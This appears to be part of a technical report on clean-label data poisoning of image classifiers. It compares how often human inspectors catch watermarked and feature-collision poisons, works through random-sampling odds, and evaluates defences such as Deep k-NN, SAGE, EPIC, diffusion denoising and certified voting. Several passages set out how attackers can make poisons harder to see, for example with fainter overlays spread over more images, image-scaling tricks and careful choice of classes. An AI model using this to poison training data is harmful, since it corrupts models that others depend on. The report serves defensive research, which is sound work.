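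Five of the 16 attacks changed only the pictures. One was the hidden-trigger backdoor of Saha and colleagues, which makes its poisons by feature collision, but the 16 did not include the *Poison Frogs* attack. The result is therefore closely relevant to collision poisons in general but only indirect evidence about watermarked ones.

The attacker measures how far a poison has moved from its base, but an inspector usually has only the poison and must judge whether it is a plausible picture of a frog. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide and already look blurred and blocky, so a little extra noise is easy to overlook. If the attacker took the base from a public website, an inspector who found the original could subtract one picture from the other to see the change, but would first need a reason to suspect that particular picture.

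An inspector learns even less from accuracy. Qiu describes a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which tests how training samples affect accuracy and removes those that lower it substantially. Shafahi and colleagues argue that such defences don't work against their poisons, which leave accuracy almost unchanged. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that networks fine-tuned on poisoned data were only slightly less accurate than networks fine-tuned on clean data. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so one more error lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and the target may not be among those pictures.

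The inspector also doesn't know the target. Someone who had the aeroplane photograph could compare it with each frog and look for its outline. Without the photograph, they would have to notice a faint trace while not knowing what it was or which class contained it. Shafahi and colleagues expect few auditors to flag the poisons under these conditions, as long as they don't see all the poisons side by side. Fifty frogs with the same faint aeroplane in the same place would look suspicious as a group, even if each could pass as a poor photograph.

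A person cannot see what makes a collision harmful. The calculated changes look as faint as random noise of the same size, even though such noise would hardly move the features. An inspector can recognise a collision only by running the picture through a suitable feature extractor, as some automated defences do.

### How many poisons a random check would find

People can't look at every picture in a very large dataset. At one second per picture, one person would need more than twelve years without a break to view the 400 million in LAION-400M. Inspectors can therefore only check a sample of the pictures, which may contain few poisons or none.

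Suppose the inspector checks 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at random. The sample contains one of the 50 poisons on average. Each poison has a 98 percent chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample contains none is about

0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.36

or 36 percent. The chance that it contains two or more, which the inspector would need in order to notice a repeated overlay, is about 26 percent.

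An inspector may see a poison without recognising it. The last two columns of the table apply the rates from Zeng and colleagues, assuming that the inspector flags 14 percent of the poisons and 9.13 percent of the clean pictures. The 9.13 percent is the average false-alarm rate across all 16 attacks.

| Pictures checked | Poisons among them, on average | Chance of no poisons | Poisons flagged, on average | Clean pictures flagged, on average |
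|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.07 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 36% | 0.14 | 91 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% | 0.42 | 274 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.7 | 456 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 0% | 7 | 4,560 |

If inspectors checked the whole dataset and discarded everything they flagged, they would lose about 9 percent of the clean pictures and leave 43 of the 50 poisons in place. The real figures could be better or worse. The professionals knew they were looking for poisons, which made up a tenth of their pictures, whereas an ordinary annotator has no such warning and would see one poison in a thousand pictures.

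Whether an inspector is more likely to miss a poison because it was not sampled or because it looks clean depends on the attack. The from-scratch benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues allows 500 poisons among 50,000 pictures. A random sample of 1,000 contains ten poisons on average and has only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of containing none, so the attack is likely to stay hidden only if the poisons look clean. The dog-and-fish experiment used a single poison in a training set of only 1,801 pictures. One person could look at all of them in a few hours, and finding the poison would end the attack.

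### Visible overlays and damaged pictures

In poorly made poisons, the faint copy of the target is often the most visible part. Shafahi and colleagues show frogs with overlays of various aeroplanes at different opacities. They judge a 30 percent overlay often hard to recognise in a CIFAR-10 picture and a 50 percent overlay noticeable. They add that frogs with aeroplane overlays look more disturbed than dogs with bird overlays at the same opacity.

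The blending formula helps explain these judgements. Suppose the aeroplane has brightness 60 and the sky behind it has brightness 200, so its outline is an edge of 140 levels. At 30 percent opacity, that edge shrinks to 42 levels in the frog picture, while the frog's own edges keep 70 percent of their strength. It may be hard to see among textured leaves, but would probably be obvious on a smooth background. At 50 percent, the aeroplane and the frog have equal weight, and the result looks like a double exposure. Aeroplanes are also often photographed against bright, even skies, which could lighten a whole dark frog picture. This may be why they make worse overlays than birds, though Shafahi and colleagues don't give a reason.

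Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, judged the 30 percent overlay more harshly, describing the target as visible in the poisons they made for 50 randomly chosen pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They also showed that an attacker can hide the overlay in a larger picture so that it appears only when software shrinks the picture for training. This is a good reason to inspect pictures at the size the network receives.

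These views conflict less than they seem to. An annotator can notice a faint aeroplane in the picture and still label it "frog", as Shafahi and colleagues expect. An auditor looking for tampering can find the same picture suspicious.

Optimising the collision can distort an image more visibly than the overlay does. Zhu and colleagues expected human workers to notice the traces of fish in their colliding pictures of hooks. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that some attacks described as clean-label are not clean-label. Their poisoned cat image was unrecognisable, so an annotator would have had no reason to label it "cat".

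The penalty in the original attack allows such damage because it discourages large changes but does not forbid them. If a picture has 3,072 values between 0 and 1 and every value changes by 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, the squared distance is 3,072 × 0.2² ≈ 123. With β = 0.1, the penalty is only about 12. In the earlier example with a single feature, closing the gap of 24 reduces the other term by 24² = 576, so the algorithm would make changes of 51 levels if a collision required them. The penalty also excludes the overlay, because the attacker adds it first and then measures changes from the watermarked picture.

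A limit on pixel changes prevents visible noise only if the limit is small. With Convex Polytope's limit of 25.5 levels, Schwarzschild and colleagues still obtained an extremely noisy poison from a picture of an aeroplane. Their benchmark uses a limit of 8 levels, following common practice in research on evasion attacks.

A 30 percent overlay rarely fits within that bound of 8 levels. It changes each pixel by 0.3 times the difference between the target and the base, so it exceeds the bound wherever the two differ by more than about 27 levels. If the brightness values in both pictures were random and evenly spread from 0 to 255, about 80 percent of the pixels would exceed the bound, and the average change would be 25.5 levels. Real pictures with similar backgrounds may differ much less, but most overlays at this opacity would still exceed the bound over large areas.

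### Strength against visibility

In full fine-tuning, the changes that make the attack strong also make it visible. The attack that worked in most trials used poisons that a careful person might notice. A fainter overlay succeeded less often, and feature collision almost always failed under a bound of 8 levels.

In last-layer retraining, the attacker can avoid this trade-off because a collision is enough without an overlay. In the dog-and-fish experiment, pixel changes of at most 2 levels were sufficient, so visual inspection is least useful in this setting, where a single poison poses the greatest danger.

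An attacker who needs an overlay can make it less noticeable by using more poisons at a lower opacity, although each additional poison gives an inspector another chance to notice something. The attacker can also choose classes for which the overlay is less visible. The bird overlays on dogs looked cleaner than the aeroplane overlays on frogs and also succeeded more often, so a more visible poison is not always more effective.

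Qiu notes that an attacker can't rely on a simple distance measure to decide how strong an overlay can be, and probably has to inspect the poisons by eye. For example, brightening a whole picture by 10 levels looks like a slightly longer exposure. Raising half the pixels by 10 levels and lowering the other half by 10 puts the picture at the same distance from the original, but if the two halves form the outline of an aeroplane, a person may see the aeroplane.

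Placing the target openly in the background would remove the need for a faint overlay, but this idea is untested. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from different classes but have only one label, so an inspector could see an aeroplane clearly behind a frog and have no reason to object. The attacker would still have to match the lighting and edges well enough to avoid an obvious montage. It is also unclear how much of the target the picture must contain for the attack to work.

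### Tests with people

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people can pick out the watermarked poisons in *Poison Frogs*. Claims about how visible the poisons are rest on examples that researchers selected and judged themselves. Apart from the work of Zeng and colleagues, the closest evidence comes from related attacks.

*The Alignment Illusion* includes a blind study of pictures made by feature collision with a bound of 8 levels. The attack poisons preference data, which consists of pairs of generated pictures labeled with the one people preferred. The attacker needs annotators to choose the poisoned picture without being told to. Three annotators judged each of 120 pairs and preferred the poisoned picture in 91.67 percent. When asked to look for problems, they flagged only 0.83 percent of the poisoned pictures.

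These poisons were fairly subtle even for their bound. Their signal-to-noise ratio averaged above 35 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of less than 5 brightness levels. They also came from image generators, and annotators may tolerate odd textures more in generated pictures than in photographs. The result is evidence that collisions can escape notice, but it doesn't cover 30 percent overlays.

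*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested whether 20 people could find the one poisoned picture in each group of five. The participants had learned beforehand what backdoor triggers typically look like, but they did no better than guessing, which would be wrong 80 percent of the time. There were 200 groups for each of three datasets, so the finding doesn't depend on a few favourable examples. However, these poisons carried a hidden trigger, so they differ from the kind this report covers.

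People do much better in some other tests. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked whether each photograph had been altered. The alterations came from evasion attacks with bounds of 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels. Participants did poorly at the two smallest bounds, but they spotted most of the altered photographs at a bound of 4 and more than 80 percent at a bound of 8. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that alterations at a bound of 8 may be too easy to notice for an attack to count as truly successful.

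Participants in this test had two advantages that someone checking a training set normally lacks. They first saw a clean picture next to a strongly altered one, so they knew what to look for. They could also compare versions of the same photograph, because the 50 test pictures showed only ten photographs, each in a clean version and four altered ones. Their poor results at 2 levels are more informative because they had this help, and 2 levels was enough for the attack on dogs and fish.

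*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested a different evasion attack by having people sort 25 altered and 25 clean pictures. They identified only 27.4 percent of the altered pictures when the bound was 8 levels and 42 percent when it was 16. Redgrave and Czajka's participants, by contrast, caught most alterations at the 8-level bound.

The pattern of the changes probably explains part of the gap. In a second test from the same paper, ten people saw 40 pictures altered by four attacks, all with a bound of 16 levels, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84 percent of the pictures from one attack, 54 percent from another and about 30 percent from each of the other two. Because everyone had to choose half the pictures, these figures rank the attacks by how altered their pictures looked but don't measure how often people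 would notice the changes unprompted. They do show that a pixel bound alone doesn't determine whether a poison is visible.

Vision-language models could check far more pictures than people can, but there seems to be no published test of how well they detect these poisons either. They also represent pictures as features, so a collision made for the victim's network might affect them too. If a model described the altered frog as an aeroplane, the mismatch with the label would expose the poison. If the collision didn't affect the model, it would describe a frog, as a person would, and would have to detect the overlay or the noise instead.

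## Finding poisons by their features, and training so that they fail

The collision that makes a poison effective also makes it detectable. The poison is labelled "frog" but lies among aeroplanes in feature space, so a program can find it by comparing its label with those of the samples around it.

### Checking each sample against its neighbours

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, used this idea to clean a dataset before the victim trains on it. Their filter, named after the k nearest neighbours it examines, works as follows:

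1. Compute the features of every training sample.
2. For each sample, find the k other samples closest to it in feature space.
3. Find the most common label among those neighbours.
4. Drop the sample if its own label is different. If several labels tie for most common and the sample has one of them, keep it.

If k is too small, the filter can miss poisons that lie close together. When 50 poisons collide with the same target and k is 5, all five neighbours of a poison may be other poisons labelled "frog", so the filter keeps it. If k is more than twice the number of poisons, they can't form a majority. With k = 101, at most 49 neighbours are poisons and at least 52 are other pictures, mostly aeroplanes. "Frog" could still be the most common label if those 52 pictures came from many classes, but Peri and colleagues found that a neighbourhood usually contained only two classes. The defender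 doesn't know how many poisons there are, but can choose a large k.

Peri and colleagues tested the filter on poisons that had already succeeded against an undefended network. They used 16 sets of 50 watermarked collision poisons, made for the small AlexNet from *Poison Frogs*, and 102 sets of five Convex Polytope poisons, which surround the target in feature space. They set k to 5,000 for the collision poisons and 50 for the polytope poisons, about the number of samples per class in each case. They also tried three simpler filters. The first removes the samples farthest from the centre of their class. The second, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), draws a boundary around most of a class and removes the samples outside it. The third removes samples at random.

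| Filter | Collision poisons removed | Clean images removed | Polytope poisons removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance to class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

Every attack failed after Deep k-NN filtering. In the collision test, the filter removed 0.6 percent of the clean images, or about 300, which is six for every poison. This loss hardly matters in a training set of 50,000.

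Filtering by distance to the class centre did well in the polytope test partly by luck. The filter removes a fixed share of each class, here about five of 50 pictures, which happened to be the number of poisons. In the collision test it also removed as many pictures as there were poisons, but half of the pictures it removed were clean frogs. The filter ignores which other class a sample is near, so it treats an unusual frog much like a frog that lies among aeroplanes.

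If k is more than about twice the number of samples per class, a clean picture has so many neighbours from other classes that the filter may drop it. Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the class size. They found that accuracy fell slightly when k was above this range and sharply when it was more than four times the class size.

The filter also needs enough samples of the target's true class to outvote the poisons. When that class had less than 70 percent as many samples as the others, the filter stopped fewer attacks. Duplicating its samples until the classes were equal in size made the filter almost perfect again.

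In both tests, the features came from a network trained only on clean data. This matters because a successful watermarked attack moves the target and the poisons into the base class together. If the defender used features from the poisoned network, the poisons might have frog images as neighbours and pass the check.

### How later attacks fared against the filters

Aghakhani and colleagues tested the same filter against Bullseye Polytope, which places the target at the centre of the poisons. The victim retrained the last layer on 500 pictures, and the table shows how often each attack still succeeded.

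| k | Convex Polytope, 5 poisons | Bullseye, 5 poisons | Convex Polytope, 10 poisons | Bullseye, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 37.25% | 42.50% | 51.25% | 57.75% |
| 1 | 6.75% | 20.50% | 14.00% | 49.25% |
| 4 | 2.50% | 14.75% | 12.50% | 46.75% |
| 8 | 0% | 1.25% | 3.25% | 31.25% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0% | 2.25% | 26.50% |
| 22 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.25% |

Bullseye Polytope survived small values of k much better, but it failed once k reached about twice the number of poisons. Stopping five poisons completely required removing about 26 pictures, or 5 percent of the data, and only a fifth of these were poisons. That loss matters more to a victim with 500 pictures than to one with 50,000.

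The filter based on class centres did much worse as the number of poisons grew. Against ten Bullseye poisons, it had to remove more than 18 percent of the data. Against 25 poisons, removing 40 percent lowered the attack's success only from 75 to 70 percent, because each clean picture it removed gave the remaining poisons more influence.

The Deep k-NN filter missed most of the poisons when the true class had fewer samples than there were poisons. It was also less effective when the target belonged to none of the victim's classes. When Aghakhani and colleagues used photographs of flowers as targets and "ship" as the base class, the attack still succeeded 66 percent of the time with k = 50. Stopping it required a k above 150, which removed more than 70 pictures, 45 of them clean. These attackers did not know about the filter, but one who did could place extra poisons near the existing ones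 to help them pass.

The filter finds far fewer poisons when a pixel bound keeps their features from reaching the target's. In 2026, Han and colleagues tested it on 500 poisons among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with k = 5,000. At a bound of 8 levels, it removed on average 34 collision poisons, 65 Bullseye poisons and 19 gradient-matching poisons, which imitate the training effect of a mislabelled target. At 22 levels, it removed 115, 219 and 56. Since k was ten times the number of poisons, the poisons could not have formed a majority of any picture's k nearest neighbours. Most of them probably stayed among clean pictures of their own class.

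Even so, Bullseye Polytope's success rate at 8 levels fell from 100 to 20 percent, and gradient matching's from 75 to 10 percent. The poisons that the filter catches may be the ones closest to the target, which contribute most to the misclassification. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, also found that the number of poisons removed was a poor predictor of the attack's success. In their test, gradient matching succeeded 3 percent of the time after Deep k-NN removed only 31 of its 500 poisons, while Bullseye Polytope succeeded 25 percent of the time even after Deep k-NN removed 431 of 500.

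The filter may not have caused all of these drops in attack success. In the gradient-matching test by Han and colleagues, it removed 205 pictures, or 0.4 percent of the data, yet accuracy fell from 94.9 to 89.7 percent. Removing so little data should not lower accuracy that much. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin saw a similar drop in accuracy after removing 1 percent. If the defended networks were otherwise trained differently, that difference could also have weakened the attack.

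### Methods built for backdoors

Two well-known filters look for a group of unusual samples within each class. Spectral signatures searches for a direction in feature space along which some samples stand out. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups by their features and flags the smaller one. Both suit poisons that share a trigger. Abbasi and colleagues describe such filters as effective against many poisons with wrong labels or visible patches.

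Triggerless poisons don't always form a cluster. A single collision poison doesn't, and Peri and colleagues point out that Convex Polytope poisons surround the target without always forming an identifiable cluster. Fifty poisons that collide with one target, as in the watermarked attack, might form a cluster, so clustering could work better against that attack.

These methods are unreliable even against clean-label backdoors. Han and colleagues found that activation clustering cut the success rate of one such attack, Narcissus, from 91 to 4 percent. It had almost no effect on three others, in which the attacker carefully selects the images to poison. Those attacks still succeeded 89 to 94 percent of the time.

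### Using a few known poisons

Han and colleagues assume that the defender has already identified a few poisons. Their method, SAGE, compares every training picture with a small set that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, this set had 22 pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons.

A classifier trained on 22 examples would overfit, so SAGE does not train on them at all. It uses a feature extractor trained beforehand on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset. During that training, the network had to predict each picture's class from its similarity to 200 reference pictures, which encourages it to place similar pictures close together. To check a picture x, SAGE computes

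ĝ(x) = Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>τs(x, j)</sup> g<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>τs(x, j)</sup>

Here s(x, j) is the cosine similarity between the features of x and those of verified picture j, and g<sub>j</sub> is 1 if picture j is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ determines how much the most similar pictures dominate. SAGE removes x if ĝ(x) is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13 and a picture has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the 20 clean examples. If its similarity to each of the two known poisons is 0.9, ĝ is 0.83 and SAGE removes it. If that similarity is 0.7, ĝ is 0.27 and SAGE keeps the picture.

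On CIFAR-10, SAGE found an average of 480 to 500 of the 500 poisons, whether they came from feature collision, Bullseye Polytope or gradient matching. It removed 1.5 to 2 percent of the training data, and between a third and a half of the removed pictures were clean. Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope then failed in all 20 trials at every pixel bound, and gradient matching succeeded in at most one. The result for feature collision is less impressive because the attack succeeded in only three to seven trials even without the defense. The unexplained loss of accuracy recurred, with networks trained from scratch falling from about 95 to 90 percent.

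SAGE did less well on TinyImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 Bullseye poisons. The attack succeeded in two of 20 trials, down from six, a drop that could be chance. When the verified clean pictures were a random sample instead of two from each class, SAGE needed about five known poisons and removed roughly eight to ten times as many clean pictures.

The main difficulty is finding the known poisons. If 1 percent of the pictures are poisons, an expert who recognised every poison would have to check about 200 pictures to find two. If 0.1 percent are poisons, or 50 among 50,000 pictures, the expert would have to check about 2,000. Ordinary annotators miss most clean-label poisons, so finding them takes much more care than a normal label check. SAGE can't help against an attack with a single poison, because finding that poison already solves the problem.

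Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against attackers who try to evade it. Such an attacker could make the poisons less similar to one another, though each might then be less effective. They also did not test what happens when someone mistakenly verifies a poison as clean.

### Dropping isolated samples during training

A defender can also look for poisons while the network trains. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) searched for the smallest set of poisons that made an attack succeed. About 8 percent of the 500 poisons were necessary for gradient matching on a network trained from scratch, compared with about 90 percent of the poisons for Bullseye Polytope on a frozen extractor. They explain that a small change to a picture can rarely match the target's gradient across a whole network, but can match it much more easily in the last layer.

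The effective poisons have unusual gradients, so training on them changes the weights in a different direction from training on other pictures of their class. They also differ from one another because they started as different pictures. The defence, called EPIC, uses this isolation:

1. Train normally for several epochs.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative samples so that every sample's gradient is close to that of some representative.
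3. Assign each sample to its nearest representative.
4. Drop any representative that has no other sample assigned to it.
5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few epochs.

Computing full gradients would be slow, so EPIC uses only the gradient with respect to the last layer's input. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark with a bound of 8 levels, it reduced gradient matching's success from 45 percent to 2.3 percent, while accuracy fell from 94.95 to 92.5 percent. Stronger settings reduced success to 1 percent or less but lowered accuracy by another three to five points. Against attacks on a frozen extractor, EPIC reduced Bullseye Polytope's success from 86 to 1 percent and feature collision's from 40 to 0 percent, without lowering accuracy.

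Yang and colleagues also compared several defences against gradient matching in a shorter run of 40 epochs.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 15 min |
| Deep k-NN | 21% | 91.9% | 2 h 25 min |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 40 min |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 31 min |
| Clipped and noisy gradients | 2% | 70.3% | 16 min |
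| Adversarial poisoning | 1% | 90.7% | 2 h 2 min |
| EPIC, mildest setting | 2.7% | 90.9% | 22 min |

Without a defence, the attack succeeded almost twice as often after 200 epochs of training as after 40, so testing a defence with a short training run can make it look better than it is.

Han and colleagues confirmed that EPIC weakens these attacks on CIFAR-10, but found greater drawbacks. When they trained the network from scratch, EPIC dropped about 40 percent of the training set, including fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons. Gradient matching then succeeded in 5 to 10 percent of trials. On TinyImageNet, Yang and colleagues reported that EPIC reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 40 percent to zero in ten trials, while Han and colleagues found that it stayed at 30 percent in 20 trials.

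To evade EPIC, an attacker would need effective poisons whose gradients lie close together. Yang and colleagues expect this to be hard but did not test it. Exact collisions would seem to meet this requirement, since poisons with identical features and labels have identical gradients in the last layer. EPIC nevertheless removed 388 of 500 collision poisons in the 2026 tests at 8 levels, perhaps because the pixel bound kept the collisions from being exact.

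### Making the poisons less effective

Other defences leave the poisons in the training data and try to reduce their effect. The simplest is data augmentation, but attackers can allow for it when they make the poisons. Yang and colleagues used flips and crops in all their CIFAR-10 tests, and gradient matching still succeeded 45 percent of the time when no other defence was used.

Adding noise to the pictures can also help. A 2022 method called friendly noise calculates a disturbance for each picture that barely affects the network's accuracy, then adds it and weak random noise during training. When Hong, Carlini and Kurakin tested the method at a bound of 16 levels, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 10 percent of the time and gradient matching 8 percent.

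Limiting the influence of individual samples also works against both attacks, because poisons can have unusually large gradients. Differentially private training, developed to protect personal data, limits the size of each sample's gradient and adds random noise. In the tests by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, it reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100 to 7 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. Gradient matching's success rate was 4 percent under this training, but the accuracy of networks trained from scratch fell to 76 percent.

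Peri and colleagues tested adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered inputs with correct labels. They gave the victim a feature extractor trained this way, with alterations of up to 8 levels. This stopped 98.6 percent of the Convex Polytope attacks that had succeeded without it, but lowered average accuracy from 94 to 85 percent. They recommend Deep k-NN instead when the victim doesn't also need protection against altered inputs at test time.

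Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 96 percent of the time when Hong, Carlini and Kurakin used adversarial training with alterations of up to 4 levels. They suggest that the poisons are already adversarial examples, so training may change them little further. Timing may also matter, because in the earlier test adversarial training shaped the feature extractor, and the attacker had made the poisons with ordinary networks. In the later test, the victim apparently started from an ordinary extractor that the attacker knew, so the poisons could already surround the target before adversarial training began.

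Adversarial poisoning, a 2021 defence by Geiping and others, adapts the idea to this threat. The defender makes new poisons during training and teaches the network to classify correctly despite them. In the table above, it was among the most effective defences, but it took about eight times as long as ordinary training. It may also fit too closely to the kind of poison the defender chose to make.

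### Removing the alterations by denoising

The attacker's changes to a poison are small and precise, so disturbing the picture can destroy them. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin add random noise to every training picture and then remove it with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The result looks much like the original but has lost most of the attacker's changes. The defender does not have to find the poisons, since every picture gets the same treatment.

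The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 16 levels, with accuracy in brackets. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the added noise.

| Attack | No denoising | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, transfer learning | 68.8% (93.6%) | 0% (93.3%) | 0% (92.7%) | 0% (90.8%) |
| Bullseye Polytope, transfer learning | 100% (93.5%) | 0% (93.3%) | 0% (92.7%) | 1% (90.8%) |
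| Gradient matching, from scratch | 65% (92.3%) | 9% (86.5%) | 3% (71.9%) | 9% (46.0%) |

In transfer learning, light denoising stopped both attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Training from scratch was much more sensitive to the loss of detail. The rise in attack success to 9 percent at σ = 0.5 probably doesn't mean that the poisons became effective again, because a network that is wrong 54 percent of the time would choose any particular wrong class in about 6 percent of cases by chance.

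Light denoising does not always work. When Hong, Carlini and Kurakin limited the total change to a picture instead of the change to each pixel, gradient matching still succeeded 54 percent of the time at σ = 0.1, down from 71 percent. On TinyImageNet, feature collision's success rate fell from 79 to 3 percent at this noise level, but Bullseye Polytope still succeeded every time, and stopping most of its attacks took more noise.

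### What a certificate guarantees

All the success rates so far are for particular attacks, and a new attack might do better. A certificate is a proof that no change to the training data within stated limits could alter a given prediction. For example, the limits might allow the attacker to change ten samples by up to 8 brightness levels, or to replace ten samples with anything.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A prediction is *certified stable* if no permitted change alters it, and *certified correct* if it is also right. A stable prediction can be wrong, as when a network labels an aeroplane a ship under every permitted change. A certification method is *sound* if every guarantee it gives is true, and *complete* if it certifies every prediction for which the guarantee holds. Most methods are sound but incomplete,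 so a prediction without a certificate may still be safe.

The defender can often compute a certificate from data that already contains poisons. If the attacker's changes stayed within the certificate's limits, the certificate also covers the original clean dataset, so training on that dataset would have given the same prediction.

Voting gives the easiest certificate to understand. In Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, the defender uses a fixed rule to divide the training set into separate parts, trains a network on each and takes the majority vote. According to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), the rule must place each sample without regard to any other sample the attacker may have changed. Adding one poisoned sample then affects only one part, and so changes at most one vote.

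Suppose 250 networks vote on the target, and 180 vote for "aeroplane", 60 for "frog" and 10 for other classes. Each added poison can turn at most one aeroplane vote into a frog vote, narrowing the 120-vote gap by two. Fewer than 60 added poisons therefore cannot change the answer, however the attacker makes them. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) points out that this calculation assumes the worst about every network. For poisoned labels, examining how the networks behave can give a stronger guarantee.

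The voting method lowers accuracy because each of 250 networks would learn from only 200 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures. Run-off election, a later refinement of the method, reached 70.2 percent accuracy in a comparison by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin that used 500 poisons, and gradient matching still succeeded in 10 percent of trials. Under the simple vote, even a unanimous result from 250 networks certifies a prediction against fewer than 125 poisons.

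Denoising can provide a different certificate, which limits the size of the changes instead of the number of poisons. The defender repeats the denoising with fresh noise, trains a network on each version of the dataset and takes the majority vote. If the winning class would receive at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the prediction is safe against changes of total size up to

r = σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p)

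where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The defender estimates p from a finite number of networks, so the guarantee carries a small, chosen probability of error.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, r is about 0.58. A change of 2 brightness levels to every value in a CIFAR-10 picture has a size of √3072 × 2/255 ≈ 0.43, so the certificate covers one such poison. It does not cover two, because the limit applies to the whole training set. It also does not cover a single poison that changes every value by 8 levels, which has a size of 1.74.

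The certificate also applies only to the vote. To measure how much they could certify, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin trained 10,000 small networks, which took 1.7 days on one graphics processor. The success rates in the denoising table come from ordinary attack trials, where the poisons were far larger than any certificate covers. The attacks still failed, so either current attacks are weaker than they could be or the certificates are too conservative.

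Hong, Carlini and Kurakin also tried to recover some accuracy by first training for a few epochs on the untreated data, and they state that the guarantee still holds. It is hard to see how it could, because the proof relies on noise covering everything the attacker can influence, and the poisons have already influenced the starting weights without any noise.

A third approach, from Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, leaves the training procedure unchanged. After each training step, it calculates a range for every weight that includes all the values the attacker could have caused. If the network gives the same answer for all weights in the final ranges, the prediction is certified stable. The ranges also include many combinations of weights that no attack could produce, so the method can fail to certify some predictions that are safe.

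Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) removed this imprecision in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* by writing the attacker's changes, the whole training run and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives both the worst possible attack and the exact guarantee. The result holds only for one set of starting weights and one order of the training data. The problem also grows quickly, so they tested it on linear models with at most 320 training samples. On a set of 100 points in two classes, the solver found the exact answer within an hour only when the attacker changed five labels or fewer.
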